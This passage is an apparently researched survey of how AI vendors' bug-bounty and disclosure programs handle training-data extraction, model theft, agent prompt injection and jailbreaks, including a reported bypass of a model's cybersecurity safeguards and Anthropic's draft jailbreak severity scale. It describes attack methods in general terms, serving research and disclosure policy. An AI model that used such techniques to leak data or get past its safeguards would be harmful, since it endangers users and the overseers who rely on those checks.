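The longest of its three categories covers agents, which are products that act for a user, such as by browsing the web or sending email. OpenAI accepts reports of attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's information, if the attack works at least half the time. It also accepts reports of agents performing forbidden actions on OpenAI's website at scale, and of other agent behavior that could plausibly cause material harm. The category also covers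 flaws involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to other applications. "Data exfiltration" here means leaking what an agent can see in a user's accounts, so it doesn't include text the model memorized in training.

The second category is OpenAI's proprietary information. The third is account and platform integrity, which covers ways around bans, trust checks and controls on automated use. Quinn also lists flaws that break rate limits or let someone create accounts in bulk. The third category is indirectly connected to model theft, because copying a model's behavior takes many queries, and a copier who wants to avoid notice may need to send them from many accounts. OpenAI would consider paying for a report of the flaw that made this possible, even if it paid nothing for the copy itself.

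Rewards go up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. The top reward requires a report of a severe, consistently reproducible problem, with clear recommendations for dealing with it. OpenAI keeps discretion over every reward. In the first few days it rewarded two reports, averaging $500 according to Quinn. Jailbreaks remain outside the public program, but OpenAI runs restricted bounties for particular harms. One of these, a biology program, pays up to $50,000, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*.

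Extraction attacks could have trouble meeting a reviewer's standard for consistency. The 50% threshold applies to hijacked agents, but an engineer might well expect a similar success rate in other reports. Cooper and colleagues use a far lower threshold of one in a thousand. A reporter could get around this by supplying a program that sends the prompt several thousand times, which would succeed almost every time even though each attempt would usually fail.

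### What counts as proprietary information

The proprietary-information category has two entries. One covers "model generations that return proprietary information related to reasoning", presumably the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which OpenAI has generally not shown customers in raw form. The other covers "vulnerabilities that expose other OpenAI proprietary information". OpenAI doesn't define that phrase, and it never mentions training data, weights, architecture or copying in its announcement. Any claim that the second entry covers them is therefore an inference from its brief wording.

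Partial weights fit those words best. A model's unreleased weights are clearly OpenAI's proprietary information, as is an unpublished hidden dimension, and an API that reveals either could reasonably be called vulnerable. The entry also doesn't require the stolen parameters to be complete, as Google does. A reviewer could still object that the program's rules, as SecurityWeek describes them, cover flaws that could lead to "material harm", and that knowing one dimension of a model does little harm. A recovered layer would be a stronger submission than a recovered dimension, and either might end up with the security team.

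Memorized training data fits the entry less well, because much of it doesn't belong to OpenAI. The tenant wrote her letter, and including it in a training set doesn't make it OpenAI's proprietary information in any ordinary sense. The entry could more easily cover text that OpenAI had commissioned for training and kept secret. Ownership would then matter more than sensitivity, the reverse of Google's 2023 criteria, under which Google paid for leaks of sensitive information whether or not it owned the information. A researcher might argue that the selection of training data is a trade secret, so any recovered passage reveals part of it. But that argument would also cover a page of *Harry Potter*, which OpenAI probably didn't mean to pay for.

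Functional copying fits worst, because the copier trains on answers that OpenAI deliberately gives its customers, and no single answer has to contain a secret. The exception is an answer that reveals the model's hidden reasoning. That reasoning would be especially useful for training a copy because it shows how the original reaches its answers. This may be why OpenAI listed reasoning separately, though the announcement doesn't explain the choice. A researcher who found a way to extract the reasoning could submit it under the first entry without training a copy.

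### The case-by-case clause

OpenAI says it may still treat a finding outside the three categories as in scope for a reward if it involves "direct paths to user harm and actionable, discrete remediation steps".

A leak of private records from the model's memory arguably meets the first condition, because the tenant is harmed as soon as the model shows her letter to a stranger. But the condition refers to a "user", and she may never have opened ChatGPT. A reviewer who took the word literally could reject a serious privacy breach because the victim wasn't a user, though OpenAI probably didn't intend that.

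The second condition is harder to meet, because the letter is stored in the model's weights. OpenAI could take the discrete step of filtering out that one letter, but the model would still contain everything else it had memorized. Training a new model on cleaner data would address the cause, but few people would call that discrete. A reporter also knows little about how OpenAI trains or filters its models, and so would struggle to recommend anything more specific.

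An attack with a peculiar trigger has better prospects. If a meaningless string of words makes the model output private text, OpenAI can block the string or stop the model from responding to it that way. The memorized text remains, and another trigger may extract it, but the report gives engineers something specific to fix. The clause therefore favors an attack with an obvious patch over a careful measurement of how much private text a model has memorized, even though the measurement might reveal the larger problem.

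Partial model theft, by contrast, can have a remedy as simple as returning fewer scores through the API, but the immediate loss is OpenAI's, not a user's. A researcher who finds a way to do it would do better to submit it as exposed proprietary information. A researcher who extracted the tenant's letter would have no such alternative in the safety bounty and would have to rely on the case-by-case clause or write a paper.

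## Microsoft, Anthropic, other vendors and independent buyers

OpenAI's rules don't make clear which program, if any, would pay a researcher who got a model to recite a letter from its training data. Microsoft's severity classification is easier to use because it has separate rows for reconstructed training data, membership inference and stolen models. But Microsoft's Copilot bounty, which uses the classification, pays fairly little for these findings and refers some of them to OpenAI.

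### The rows of Microsoft's classification

Microsoft added AI flaws to its severity classification shortly before it opened its first AI bounty in October 2023. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced three categories. In inference manipulation, an attacker changes a model's answer to a particular request. In model manipulation, the attacker tampers with the model's training. In inferential information disclosure, which covers training-data extraction and model theft, the attacker uses the model itself to work out something about its training data, its architecture or weights, or another user's input.

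As of November 2024, Microsoft rated inferential disclosure by how confidential the affected data or model was:

| Finding | Confidential or highly confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data reconstruction | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Attribute inference | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Membership inference | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Property inference | Moderate | Low | Low |
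| Model stealing | Critical | Important | Low |
| Input extraction | Important | Low | Low |
| Prompt extraction | Not in scope | Not in scope | Not in scope |

Suppose the tenant's letter is in a Microsoft model's training data and Microsoft classes the letter as confidential. A stranger who gets the model to recite the letter has reconstructed a training record, which Microsoft rates Important. Using the model to work out the sum from a copy where it is blacked out is attribute inference, also rated Important. Showing only that the letter was in the training data is membership inference, which is rated Moderate.

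Property inference means learning something about the training data as a whole, such as what proportion of the letters came from tenants in arrears. Input extraction would apply if the tenant had pasted her letter into a chat and a stranger got the model to reveal it. Prompt extraction means recovering the developer's opening instructions, and Microsoft doesn't count it as a vulnerability.

Microsoft's criteria avoid the confusion in Google's, which equated extraction with membership inference. Microsoft also doesn't require a verbatim match; a "sufficiently accurate copy" of a training record is enough if the attacker could not have produced it without the model. Every row requires a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy, but Microsoft gives no number. Even strong membership inference attacks are often wrong, so a researcher can't know whether one would be accurate enough.

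The researcher also can't know how Microsoft classifies the data. If the letter once appeared on a public forum, Microsoft might classify it as public and rate the finding Low. A method tested only on public web pages would get no better a result, as under Google's 2023 criteria.

Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as Critical, the same as an attack that steals another user's data without the victim clicking anything. Its example is a functionally equivalent copy made using only the model's responses, so distilling a confidential model would be a Critical vulnerability. This is strange, because Google explicitly excluded distillation and it has no obvious fix. Partial extraction arguably fits Microsoft's definition better, because the definition refers to architecture or weights without requiring all of them. A reviewer might still hesitate to call one recovered layer Critical.

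These ratings may have changed since 2024. As of November 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* uses both the old name of the classification and a longer one, "Microsoft Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems". In September 2025 Microsoft removed model manipulation from the Copilot reward table to match the classification, which had probably dropped that category by then. Inferential information disclosure was still in the reward table in November 2026, which suggests that the classification still includes it, but the table doesn't show whether every row in that category remains or what the ratings are now.

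### What Copilot pays

Microsoft opened the bounty in October 2023 for the AI features of its Bing search engine, with rewards of up to $15,000. It raised the amounts on November 19, 2024. The top reward for inferential disclosure was $30,000 in late 2024 but had fallen to $8,000 by May 2026.

According to the program's revision history, Microsoft added new flaw types to the reward table on January 21, 2025, and updated the table without explanation on May 16, 2025. Either change could have lowered the reward, though the history doesn't describe any change as a cut. The cut had probably happened by February 2026, when Microsoft offered the same $8,000 maximum in a separate Microsoft 365 Copilot bounty open only to participants in a hacking event.

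Code injection, in which an attacker gets a service to run the attacker's own code, still earns up to $30,000. As of November 2026, the rewards for a complete report were:

| Flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code injection | $30,000 | $20,000 | $5,000 | $0 |
| Ordinary information disclosure | $12,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Inferential information disclosure | $8,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $0 |

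If the 2024 ratings still apply, Microsoft would pay $4,000 to a researcher who extracts a confidential letter and $8,000 to one who copies a confidential model. It would pay nothing for extracting the text of a public web page. Microsoft also pays $8,000 for a critical case of cross-site scripting, a common web flaw in which an attacker plants code in a page that other people view.

Membership inference is covered slightly better. Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot (AI) Bounty Program* announced in February 2025 that Moderate-severity findings would now qualify for rewards, so a researcher who shows that a confidential record was in the training data may earn $1,000.

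Microsoft pays $2,000 more for ordinary disclosure than for inferential disclosure. It explains that ordinary disclosure reveals data directly, while inferential disclosure lets an attacker infer something about it. A researcher could argue that a model reciting the letter word for word reveals it directly, but would probably lose because the classification puts reconstruction under inferential disclosure, on the grounds that the attacker goes through the model.

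The same distinction leads to higher rewards for break-ins. A report that a model's weights can be downloaded from a misconfigured storage account counts as an ordinary disclosure, which can earn $12,000. If the weights can be reached through code injection, the reward could be as high as $30,000, because Microsoft pays the highest award for which a report qualifies.

Incomplete reports also earn much less than before. A low-quality report of a Critical inferential disclosure could earn $2,000 in May 2026, while an incomplete one earned $800 in November. This could particularly hurt people who report extraction, because they often can't prove where the text came from.

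### Sending flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI

Under its Copilot rules, Microsoft typically pays no bounty for vulnerabilities in OpenAI's models and tells researchers to report them directly to OpenAI. Copilot has long relied on those models, so this exclusion could remove much of the coverage that the inferential disclosure row appears to offer.

If Copilot reproduces the tenant's letter because an OpenAI model memorized it, the flaw is in the model, and Microsoft could decline to pay. OpenAI's security bounty on Bugcrowd would probably exclude the same report, and its *Safety Bug Bounty* would consider it only case by case. A finding rated Important under Microsoft's classification could therefore earn nothing from either company.

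The researcher may not know which model produced the answer. Copilot could have used an OpenAI model, a version that Microsoft had trained further, or one of Microsoft's own. If the letter came from Microsoft's further training, the flaw would presumably be Microsoft's responsibility, but only the companies can check. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies in this position either forward reports to the model's developer or say which AI services they depend on, whereas Microsoft's instruction leaves that work to the researcher.

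Microsoft would handle some findings itself. Input extraction, for example, might result from how Copilot processes users' conversations and have little to do with the underlying model. The rules for the Microsoft 365 Copilot event contained no instruction about OpenAI's models, but the event paid only for Critical and Important findings, so membership inference would have earned nothing.

### Anthropic's infrastructure bounty

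As of May 7, 2026, Anthropic's public bounty on HackerOne covers only vulnerabilities in its infrastructure and code. It excludes "issues related to model content and responses", such as jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations. Researchers can email such findings to a separate address, and Anthropic runs another program that pays for some jailbreaks. Anthropic has closed its earlier disclosure program and now directs all reports to the bounty.

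The policy doesn't mention memorized data. The stranger receives the tenant's letter in a model response, so the policy, read literally, excludes it. A researcher could argue that the three examples all concern bad content, whereas this is a leak, and that the policy describes the security of user data as a top priority. That argument has some force if the letter came from a customer's conversation with Claude, Anthropic's model. It is much weaker if the letter came from a web page, because the tenant may never have been a user. The exclusion would then probably apply, and the researcher would have to report the leak by email, with no promise of a reward.

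Even if Anthropic accepted the finding, its research rules would limit a study. Researchers must do no more than needed to prove a flaw exists and must not keep any data they collect. Anthropic also pays only one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same cause, so a researcher who could extract fifty private letters by one method would have little reason to extract more than one. This incentive is sensible, and the opposite of the one in Google's Abuse VRP.

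Model theft isn't named either. A flaw that exposed stored weights would be an ordinary infrastructure flaw and clearly in scope. It is less clear whether partial extraction through the API is covered. As with OpenAI, a researcher could fairly describe it as a leak in the API, but the attack takes thousands of queries, and the research rules warn against tools that generate substantial traffic. Functional copying would need far more queries, and it relies on model responses anyway.

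Anthropic may pass the details of a report to other companies when it needs their help with a fix. If another company fixes the flaw through Anthropic's coordination, the reporter may get $100.

### Meta, Amazon, xAI and Mistral

Meta's scope page invites reports of training-data extraction much more clearly. As of April 2026, Meta asks for reports of privacy or security issues in its large language models, including leaks of training data "through tactics like model inversion or extraction attacks". Model inversion means working backward from a model's outputs to the data behind them. *Looking back at our bug bounty program in 2024* (2025) says Meta added this detail in 2024. By then, Meta had received several "impactful" reports about its generative AI tools, though these could have involved any kind of flaw.

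The clause doesn't require the text to be verbatim or non-public, or the victim to be a Meta user. The finding must still create a security or privacy risk, so the tenant's letter would probably qualify and a page of *Harry Potter* would not. Reproducibility could be an obstacle, because Piao and colleagues quote Meta as excluding AI issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

Meta's overview of its highest payouts had no entry for training data as of May 2026, so the likely reward is hard to estimate. The nearest comparisons seem to be the rewards of up to $10,000 for identifying the person behind a contact detail and up to $5,000 for revealing who runs a page. Meta's minimum reward is $500.

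Meta's scope page doesn't mention model theft. Theft isn't a concern for models whose weights Meta has released, but a researcher who partially extracted a private model would have to argue that the extraction is a "security issue" in the general sense of the clause.

Amazon divides reports among several programs. Amazon Web Services takes reports about its cloud services through a disclosure program and sends reports about Amazon's shops and devices to a public bounty. Under the public bounty, Amazon pays only for listed types of findings, and it can invite people who regularly submit good reports to a private program. Amazon also runs a bounty for Nova, its family of AI models, which is open to selected researchers and academic teams. According to CyberScoop, the Nova bounty covers prompt injection, jailbreaks and model vulnerabilities with "real-world exploitation potential".

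Extraction of private records could fit that last phrase, since a stranger could exploit the leaked information, but only invited researchers can claim the bounty. Amazon's public position is less promising for everyone else. Piao and colleagues quote Amazon as describing some AI issues as matters of "responsible AI usage" with no clear effect on application security.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, separates model safety from product security. As of February 2026, xAI sends safety issues such as prompt injection and jailbreaks to an email address and product security issues to HackerOne, where rewards run from $250 to $20,000. Its security contact file, which sets out these rules, names neither training-data extraction nor model theft.

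xAI also excludes vulnerabilities that don't affect its "users or employees". The tenant may be neither. Read literally, this would exclude even the theft of Grok's weights, since the loss would fall on the company, but xAI surely didn't intend that for a break-in. A researcher who obtained the same information by querying the model would have more reason to worry about the wording.

In *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok*, Willison relays a researcher's account from December 2024 of prompt injection flaws that could leak users' information. The researcher answered xAI's questions for several weeks, but xAI closed every report as "Informational", a rating that earns no money under its rules. He then published, giving the rejection as his reason. The flaws did not involve extraction or theft, and he had reported them privately first, so the case suggests only that a vendor's rejection can lead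 a researcher to go public.

As of June 2026, Mistral AI, a French developer, accepts reports of security vulnerabilities in its products through a disclosure program. Its commercial terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, forbid customers from performing "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its products. Customers would therefore need separate permission from Mistral to search for memorized data, and those who found it by accident would be in a safer position than those who searched for it.

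### Chinese developers

The evidence on Chinese developers is thinner and comes mostly from 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compares seven AI developers and lists "None" for DeepSeek. That entry covers bounties for flaws in models, so DeepSeek could still have a way to report ordinary security flaws.

Piao and colleagues place Huawei among vendors whose disclosure policies do not specifically address AI. A researcher could still report an extraction finding to Huawei, but with no assurance that it was in scope. On this evidence, neither DeepSeek nor Huawei had a published bounty in 2025 for extracting private text from its models.

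### Mozilla's 0DIN

Researchers can also sell model flaws to buyers other than the vendor. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs the 0Day Investigative Network (0DIN), a bounty program for flaws in widely used AI models from companies such as OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Under terms updated on October 2, 2026, its rewards range from $500 to $15,000.

The highest price, up to $15,000, is for "Weights and Layers Disclosure". That is three times Google's reported maximum for model theft and nearly twice what Microsoft pays. But 0DIN's descriptions of the finding differ. Its terms refer to extracting a closed model's intellectual property "such that it can be replicated", while its *Program Scope*, as of June 2026, refers to "extracting or deducing" a model's parameters and architectural details.

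The difference matters for partial extraction. Carlini and colleagues deduced an architectural detail, the model's hidden dimension, so their result fits the scope page. It falls far short of letting anyone replicate the model, so it doesn't meet the test in the terms. A functional copy meets that test but doesn't fit the scope page, because it replicates the model's behavior without revealing its parameters.

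As of December 2025, 0DIN's *Weights and Layers Disclosure* gave the example of a researcher who exploits the infrastructure that serves a model and retrieves its weights. 0DIN's 2026 terms seem to exclude this example, because they require a model flaw to be in the model itself and not in the software around it.

0DIN doesn't list training-data extraction, although its list is not exhaustive. Some recited text might qualify as a jailbreak. According to its scope page, 0DIN pays nothing for copyright violations on certain models, including Amazon's Nova and xAI's Grok 4, which implies that it can pay for them on others. Getting one of those other models to recite *Harry Potter* might earn $500 to $1,000, even though such a finding had little or no value under Google's 2023 criteria and Microsoft's classification. Reciting the tenant's private letter does more harm but has no obvious category.

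Researchers can send 0DIN a short summary that names the affected model and describes the flaw in general terms. 0DIN promises to tell them within three business days whether the finding is in scope and what it might earn. Researchers deciding whether to spend months on an extraction study for Google or OpenAI lack this assurance.

Verification is harder for 0DIN than for a vendor, because Mozilla has neither the training data nor the real weights of another company's closed model. It can only repeat an attack and check whether the results match.

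0DIN buys a finding under a contract, then tries to notify the vendor, which can ask for the full report. If the finding is a model flaw, 0DIN publishes the details once it decides that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. Memorized text can stay in a model's weights for as long as anyone uses the model, so a researcher who sold such a finding might have to wait a long time to publish it. A researcher who wants a conference paper would have to weigh that delay against a payment of a few thousand dollars.

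### Coverage across 264 vendors

The rules of a dozen well-known companies may not be typical of the industry. Piao and colleagues took a much wider sample of 264 distinct vendors from the research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. They looked for each vendor's disclosure policy in security contact files, on bounty platforms and through web searches.

One study found no reporting channel for 96 vendors, or 36% of its sample. About 40% ran a bounty program, and 16% ran a disclosure program without payment. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. About half of the generative model developers mentioned AI, a higher share than among the other vendors.

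The researchers divided the relevant policy text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently coded the same 100 passages, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect, so the coding seems reasonably reliable. One researcher then coded the rest. For each type of flaw, they counted how often a policy put it in or out of scope:

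| Type of finding | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Inference attacks | 4 | 1 |
| Data leakage | 4 | 2 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The study reports model extraction as in scope in 90% of cases, but that is only nine of ten cases. If each case is a different vendor, only about 3% of the 264 vendors, or 19% of the 48 that mention AI, say they accept it. The 73% of cases that exclude jailbreaks likewise amount to about 3% of the full sample, and most vendors don't mention either issue.

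The count may also mix model extraction with training-data extraction. The table has no separate row for training-data extraction, and in their review of earlier research Piao and colleagues cite a paper on extracting training data under "model inversion and extraction". They also list Meta among vendors that give significant attention to model theft, although Meta's clause concerns training data. Some of the nine policies may therefore cover extraction of the data but not the model. The study gives no reliable figure for how many vendors accept training-data extraction.

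A vendor may act on an AI report even if its policy doesn't mention AI. The coding tool Cursor had no AI-specific policy, yet its developers fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added AI categories to their submission forms, so researchers can file AI reports even when the vendor's policy doesn't cover them. The study lacked access to the rules of ten private programs, and its policy data end in August 2025, before Google launched its dedicated program and OpenAI launched its safety bounty.

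Reward information was even harder to find than scope rules, and only 33 bounty programs published any that applied to AI flaws. Twenty of them paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less. None offered a higher maximum for an AI flaw than for the most severe conventional one. Microsoft follows the same pattern, though the gap between its $8,000 reward for model theft and its $30,000 reward for code injection is especially wide.

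Coverage of model extraction also came late. Piao and colleagues date the first academic attack to 2016 and the first policies that clearly accepted such findings to 2023, when Google and Microsoft added them. For those seven years, researchers developed and published these attacks without any clear offer of a bounty.

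## Why model-behavior findings are mostly excluded, and where they are paid for

Most vendor policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. Piao and colleagues tallied the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws of any kind. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behavior was expected, five cited poor reproducibility, four cited low risk, and two said the flaws could not be patched.

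Most of these reasons take up only a phrase or two in a policy, but Google and OpenAI have explained theirs at more length. Their arguments are also relevant to training-data extraction, which happens in a similar way to a jailbreak.

### Google's and OpenAI's reasons

Google gave three reasons for excluding jailbreaks in its 2024 review of its AI bounty. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who typed it, which makes the harm to users hard to assess. It is also difficult to write a rule for when two differently worded prompts count as the same jailbreak, which Google would need because it pays the first person to report a problem. Finally, a model may have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so stopping them all may be infeasible.

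Google's reviewers also had trouble reproducing reported problems in AI products, sometimes even when the report was well written and included a clear video. Closely related models can respond differently to the same prompt, and a problem can vanish and come back as Google changes a model's tuning. Some prompts also work only occasionally under identical conditions. If a prompt works in 1% of attempts, an engineer needs around 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work.

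OpenAI objects to paying bounties for model safety issues mainly because they are not discrete bugs that can be fixed directly. Its bounty rules add that these issues often need substantial research. A company that paid for one jailbreak and blocked it could receive a slightly reworded version the next day, and could go on paying without making the model much safer.

Google took a similar position when it launched its dedicated AI program in October 2025. SecurityWeek quotes the company as saying that a reward program isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues".

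These reasons for exclusion make sense when a user coaxes a chatbot into swearing, but they are less convincing when a model explains how to make a weapon, because the people at risk are outside the session. Google acknowledged in 2024 that jailbreaks do real harm and said that researchers kept asking it to include them.

### The same reasons applied to extraction and theft

Google's point about the user's own session doesn't apply to private training data or model theft. A leak in one user's session can harm another person whose data was used in training, and model theft harms the company. Google's 2023 criteria were consistent with this, since they excluded jailbreaks but accepted some findings of training-data extraction and model theft.

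Deduplication is a problem for training-data extraction. Two researchers might recover different letters from the training data with one method, or the same letter with two methods. If the vendor pays per letter, anyone with a working method can file hundreds of reports. If it pays per method, reviewers have to decide whether two odd prompts are the same method, which is the difficulty Google described with jailbreaks. Paying per underlying cause is worse, because every leak arguably has the same cause, memorization, so only the first reporter would earn anything. Paying per method is probably the least bad choice. Deduplication is much simpler for partial model theft. A model has only one hidden dimension, so a second report showing that the API reveals it is clearly a duplicate.

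The worry about an infinite number of findings applies only partly to training-data extraction. A training set contains a finite number of private records, although the prompts that might extract them have no obvious limit. Trying to block those prompts is therefore as open-ended as trying to block jailbreaks. Filtering the model's output for known private records is an enormous but finite job, and the vendor already has the data to check against.

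Reproducibility matters less for extraction and partial theft, because the vendor can check a single success against its own data or weights. But that check can't show that a repair worked. If a prompt succeeded once in a hundred attempts before the repair, ten failures afterward are very weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

OpenAI's objection about discrete bugs applies almost fully to memorized text, but not to partial theft, which a vendor can hinder by returning fewer scores. Functional copying is the least suited to a bounty. Every copy is different, so the vendor can't easily identify duplicates, and there is no obvious flaw to repair.

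By the vendors' own reasoning, bounty programs should cover partial model theft but not functional copying. The published rules do nearly the opposite. Google's apparently exclude partial theft, while Microsoft's 2024 classification used a functional copy as its example of a Critical finding. Extraction of private training data falls between the two, mainly because it is unclear whether anyone can fix it.

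A case from June 2026 suggests that vendors may be too pessimistic about fixes. The US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published 18 days after the order, reports that the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. A classifier here is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and stops the harmful ones, so Anthropic dealt with a specific bad behavior by adding a check around the model.

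The new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests. A filter for memorized records would probably block harmless requests too. For example, it might block the tenant's request for help editing her own letter because the letter matched a private record on its list.

### Feedback buttons and their critics

Google and OpenAI both want reports of the problems they won't pay for. OpenAI provides a form and says its researchers use the reports to improve the model. Kotsovinos and Flynn recommend feedback buttons, which is sensible because reports can be hard to reproduce, and a screenshot sent to a bounty program may lack details that the buttons record. In 2024, Google instead encouraged researchers to send detailed reports to its bounty site first and mentioned the buttons as an additional route.

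In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe trying to report unsafe responses as users. Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for their developers. A user can give a response a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgment and can't find out whether anyone acted on the report. A separate form for illegal content carries a warning that submitting it doesn't guarantee any action. Both routes only let the user flag a single response, with no way to describe the method behind it, even if the same technique works on hundreds of questions.

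Barton-Cooper also emailed xAI about a jailbreak in October 2025, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He says he got only an automated reply. This is one case, and the account is his own, but a report this serious deserved more than an automated reply.

Critics worry that no one will be responsible for flaws that affect a whole model. When a bounty program accepts an ordinary bug, a product team has to decide what to do about it, but a thumbs-down creates no such duty that the reporter can see. Barton-Cooper and Gleave overstate slightly when they say that researchers outside the invited programs have "nowhere" to report the most dangerous jailbreaks, because Anthropic has asked the public to email it about safety problems since at least 2024. Their complaint is stronger as one about accountability, since an email address with no promised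 response is a poor substitute for triage.

They also dispute Google's claim that these problems take "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" to fix, because some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's quick repair of Fable 5 supports their view, although the fix targeted only one technique.

They also argue that companies may fear liability. If a company records that its model is dangerous, someone who later sues for negligence could use the record, so the company has a reason to leave reports unanswered. They give no example of a company that did this deliberately, and understaffing would explain the unanswered reports just as well. The incentive could be at least as strong for extraction, because written confirmation that a model contains the tenant's letter would be useful to her lawyer.

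Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 reported incidents and found that most incidents concerned content safety, whereas the policies focused on technical flaws. This somewhat supports the critics, but the incident database is very broad and includes discrimination and misinformation, much of which a bounty program could hardly have prevented.

Feedback buttons work better for reporting extracted training data than for reporting partial model theft. If the stranger flags the tenant's letter, Google gets the text and the model version, and can search its training data for a match. But he has no good way to explain why he thinks the letter is real, or to show that the same approach works on other people's letters. With partial model theft, he has nothing useful to flag, because no single answer reveals the problem.

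### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI do pay for one kind of jailbreak, the universal jailbreak, a single technique that reliably works across a wide range of harmful questions. Researchers must apply to join these programs, and those accepted now sign a non-disclosure agreement.

*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, published in August 2024, was Anthropic's first public call for researchers to find universal jailbreaks. It offered up to $15,000 for jailbreaks that worked against safeguards Anthropic hadn't yet released. Anthropic (2025) raised the maximum to $25,000 in May for a round on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When that round ended, Anthropic moved the participants into a new program that it now runs continuously. As of March 2026, the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offer up to $35,000 and cover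 only biological threats.

Accepted researchers get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest protected model and a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic pays on a sliding scale, using its own rubric, which researchers can't see, to judge how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. Anthropic alone decides what counts as a substantial amount of harmful information.

OpenAI ran its own campaigns one model at a time. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT's agent answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) then offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got all ten answered, and $10,000 for the first team to do so with several prompts. The April campaign, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), cut the test to five questions and kept the $25,000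 reward. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program ongoing and doubled the reward to $50,000.

These programs avoid most of the objections that the companies raise against jailbreaks. A fixed set of questions gives every researcher the same test, so reviewers know what counts as success. OpenAI's contest for GPT-5 had a clear winner, the first researcher to get all ten questions answered, and Anthropic pays only for novel techniques. Requiring a universal jailbreak limits the number of claims. Researchers in Anthropic's program attack a particular set of classifiers, which the company can retrain. And a biological weapon threatens people outside the user's session. The companies' objections therefore justify not inviting every jailbreak from everyone, but they don't rule out paying for findings about model behavior.

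A company could design an extraction bounty along the same lines by planting invented private records in a model's training data and paying the first researcher who recovers them. The company would already know the right answers, and the researcher wouldn't have to expose a real tenant's letter to prove the attack. The results might not carry over perfectly to real records, because a model may memorize planted ones more or less easily. None of the vendor programs described so far advertises such a test.

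In its 2024 review, Google said it planned to give selected researchers grants to study types of AI flaw that were out of scope, including jailbreaks. It hoped to learn how to rate their impact and recognize duplicates. Google wouldn't need to solve either problem first, because a grant pays for the work whatever the researcher finds. Grants would have suited training-data extraction for the same reason. But Google doesn't mention them in its review of 2025, and it again excluded jailbreaks from the AI program it launched in October 2025, so it may never have awarded any of these grants.

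Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute have said the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties could be useful for reducing the risk from safeguard bypasses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

### The credit card example

Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) gives an example of a flaw that Anthropic's new bounty wouldn't accept: a model outputs credit card information "in one specific, non-repeatable instance". The bounty would exclude this flaw because it is isolated and can't be repeated, not because it exposes personal data.

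A repeatable leak of credit card numbers might still not have qualified for a bounty, because Anthropic wanted techniques that produced many kinds of harmful output. The credit card example is also Axios's paraphrase and applies only to the universal jailbreak program, so it isn't evidence about Anthropic's other channels. The current version of the program is limited to biological threats, so a leak of card numbers would not qualify.

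### Anthropic's cyber jailbreak scale

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about severity. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that they could identify the same software flaws that Fable 5 had identified in the Amazon report. It concluded that the bypass was minor, but the industry had no agreed scale for rating severity. Anthropic responded by drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and opening a HackerOne program for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit reports to the program without a non-disclosure agreement, but Anthropic doesn't pay for them.

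The draft that Anthropic published scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

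The combined score gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is informational. Otherwise, reviewers can raise the calculated level, for example when no fix is likely soon or a single output is dangerous enough on its own, but they can't lower it.

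A jailbreak's capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw then would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

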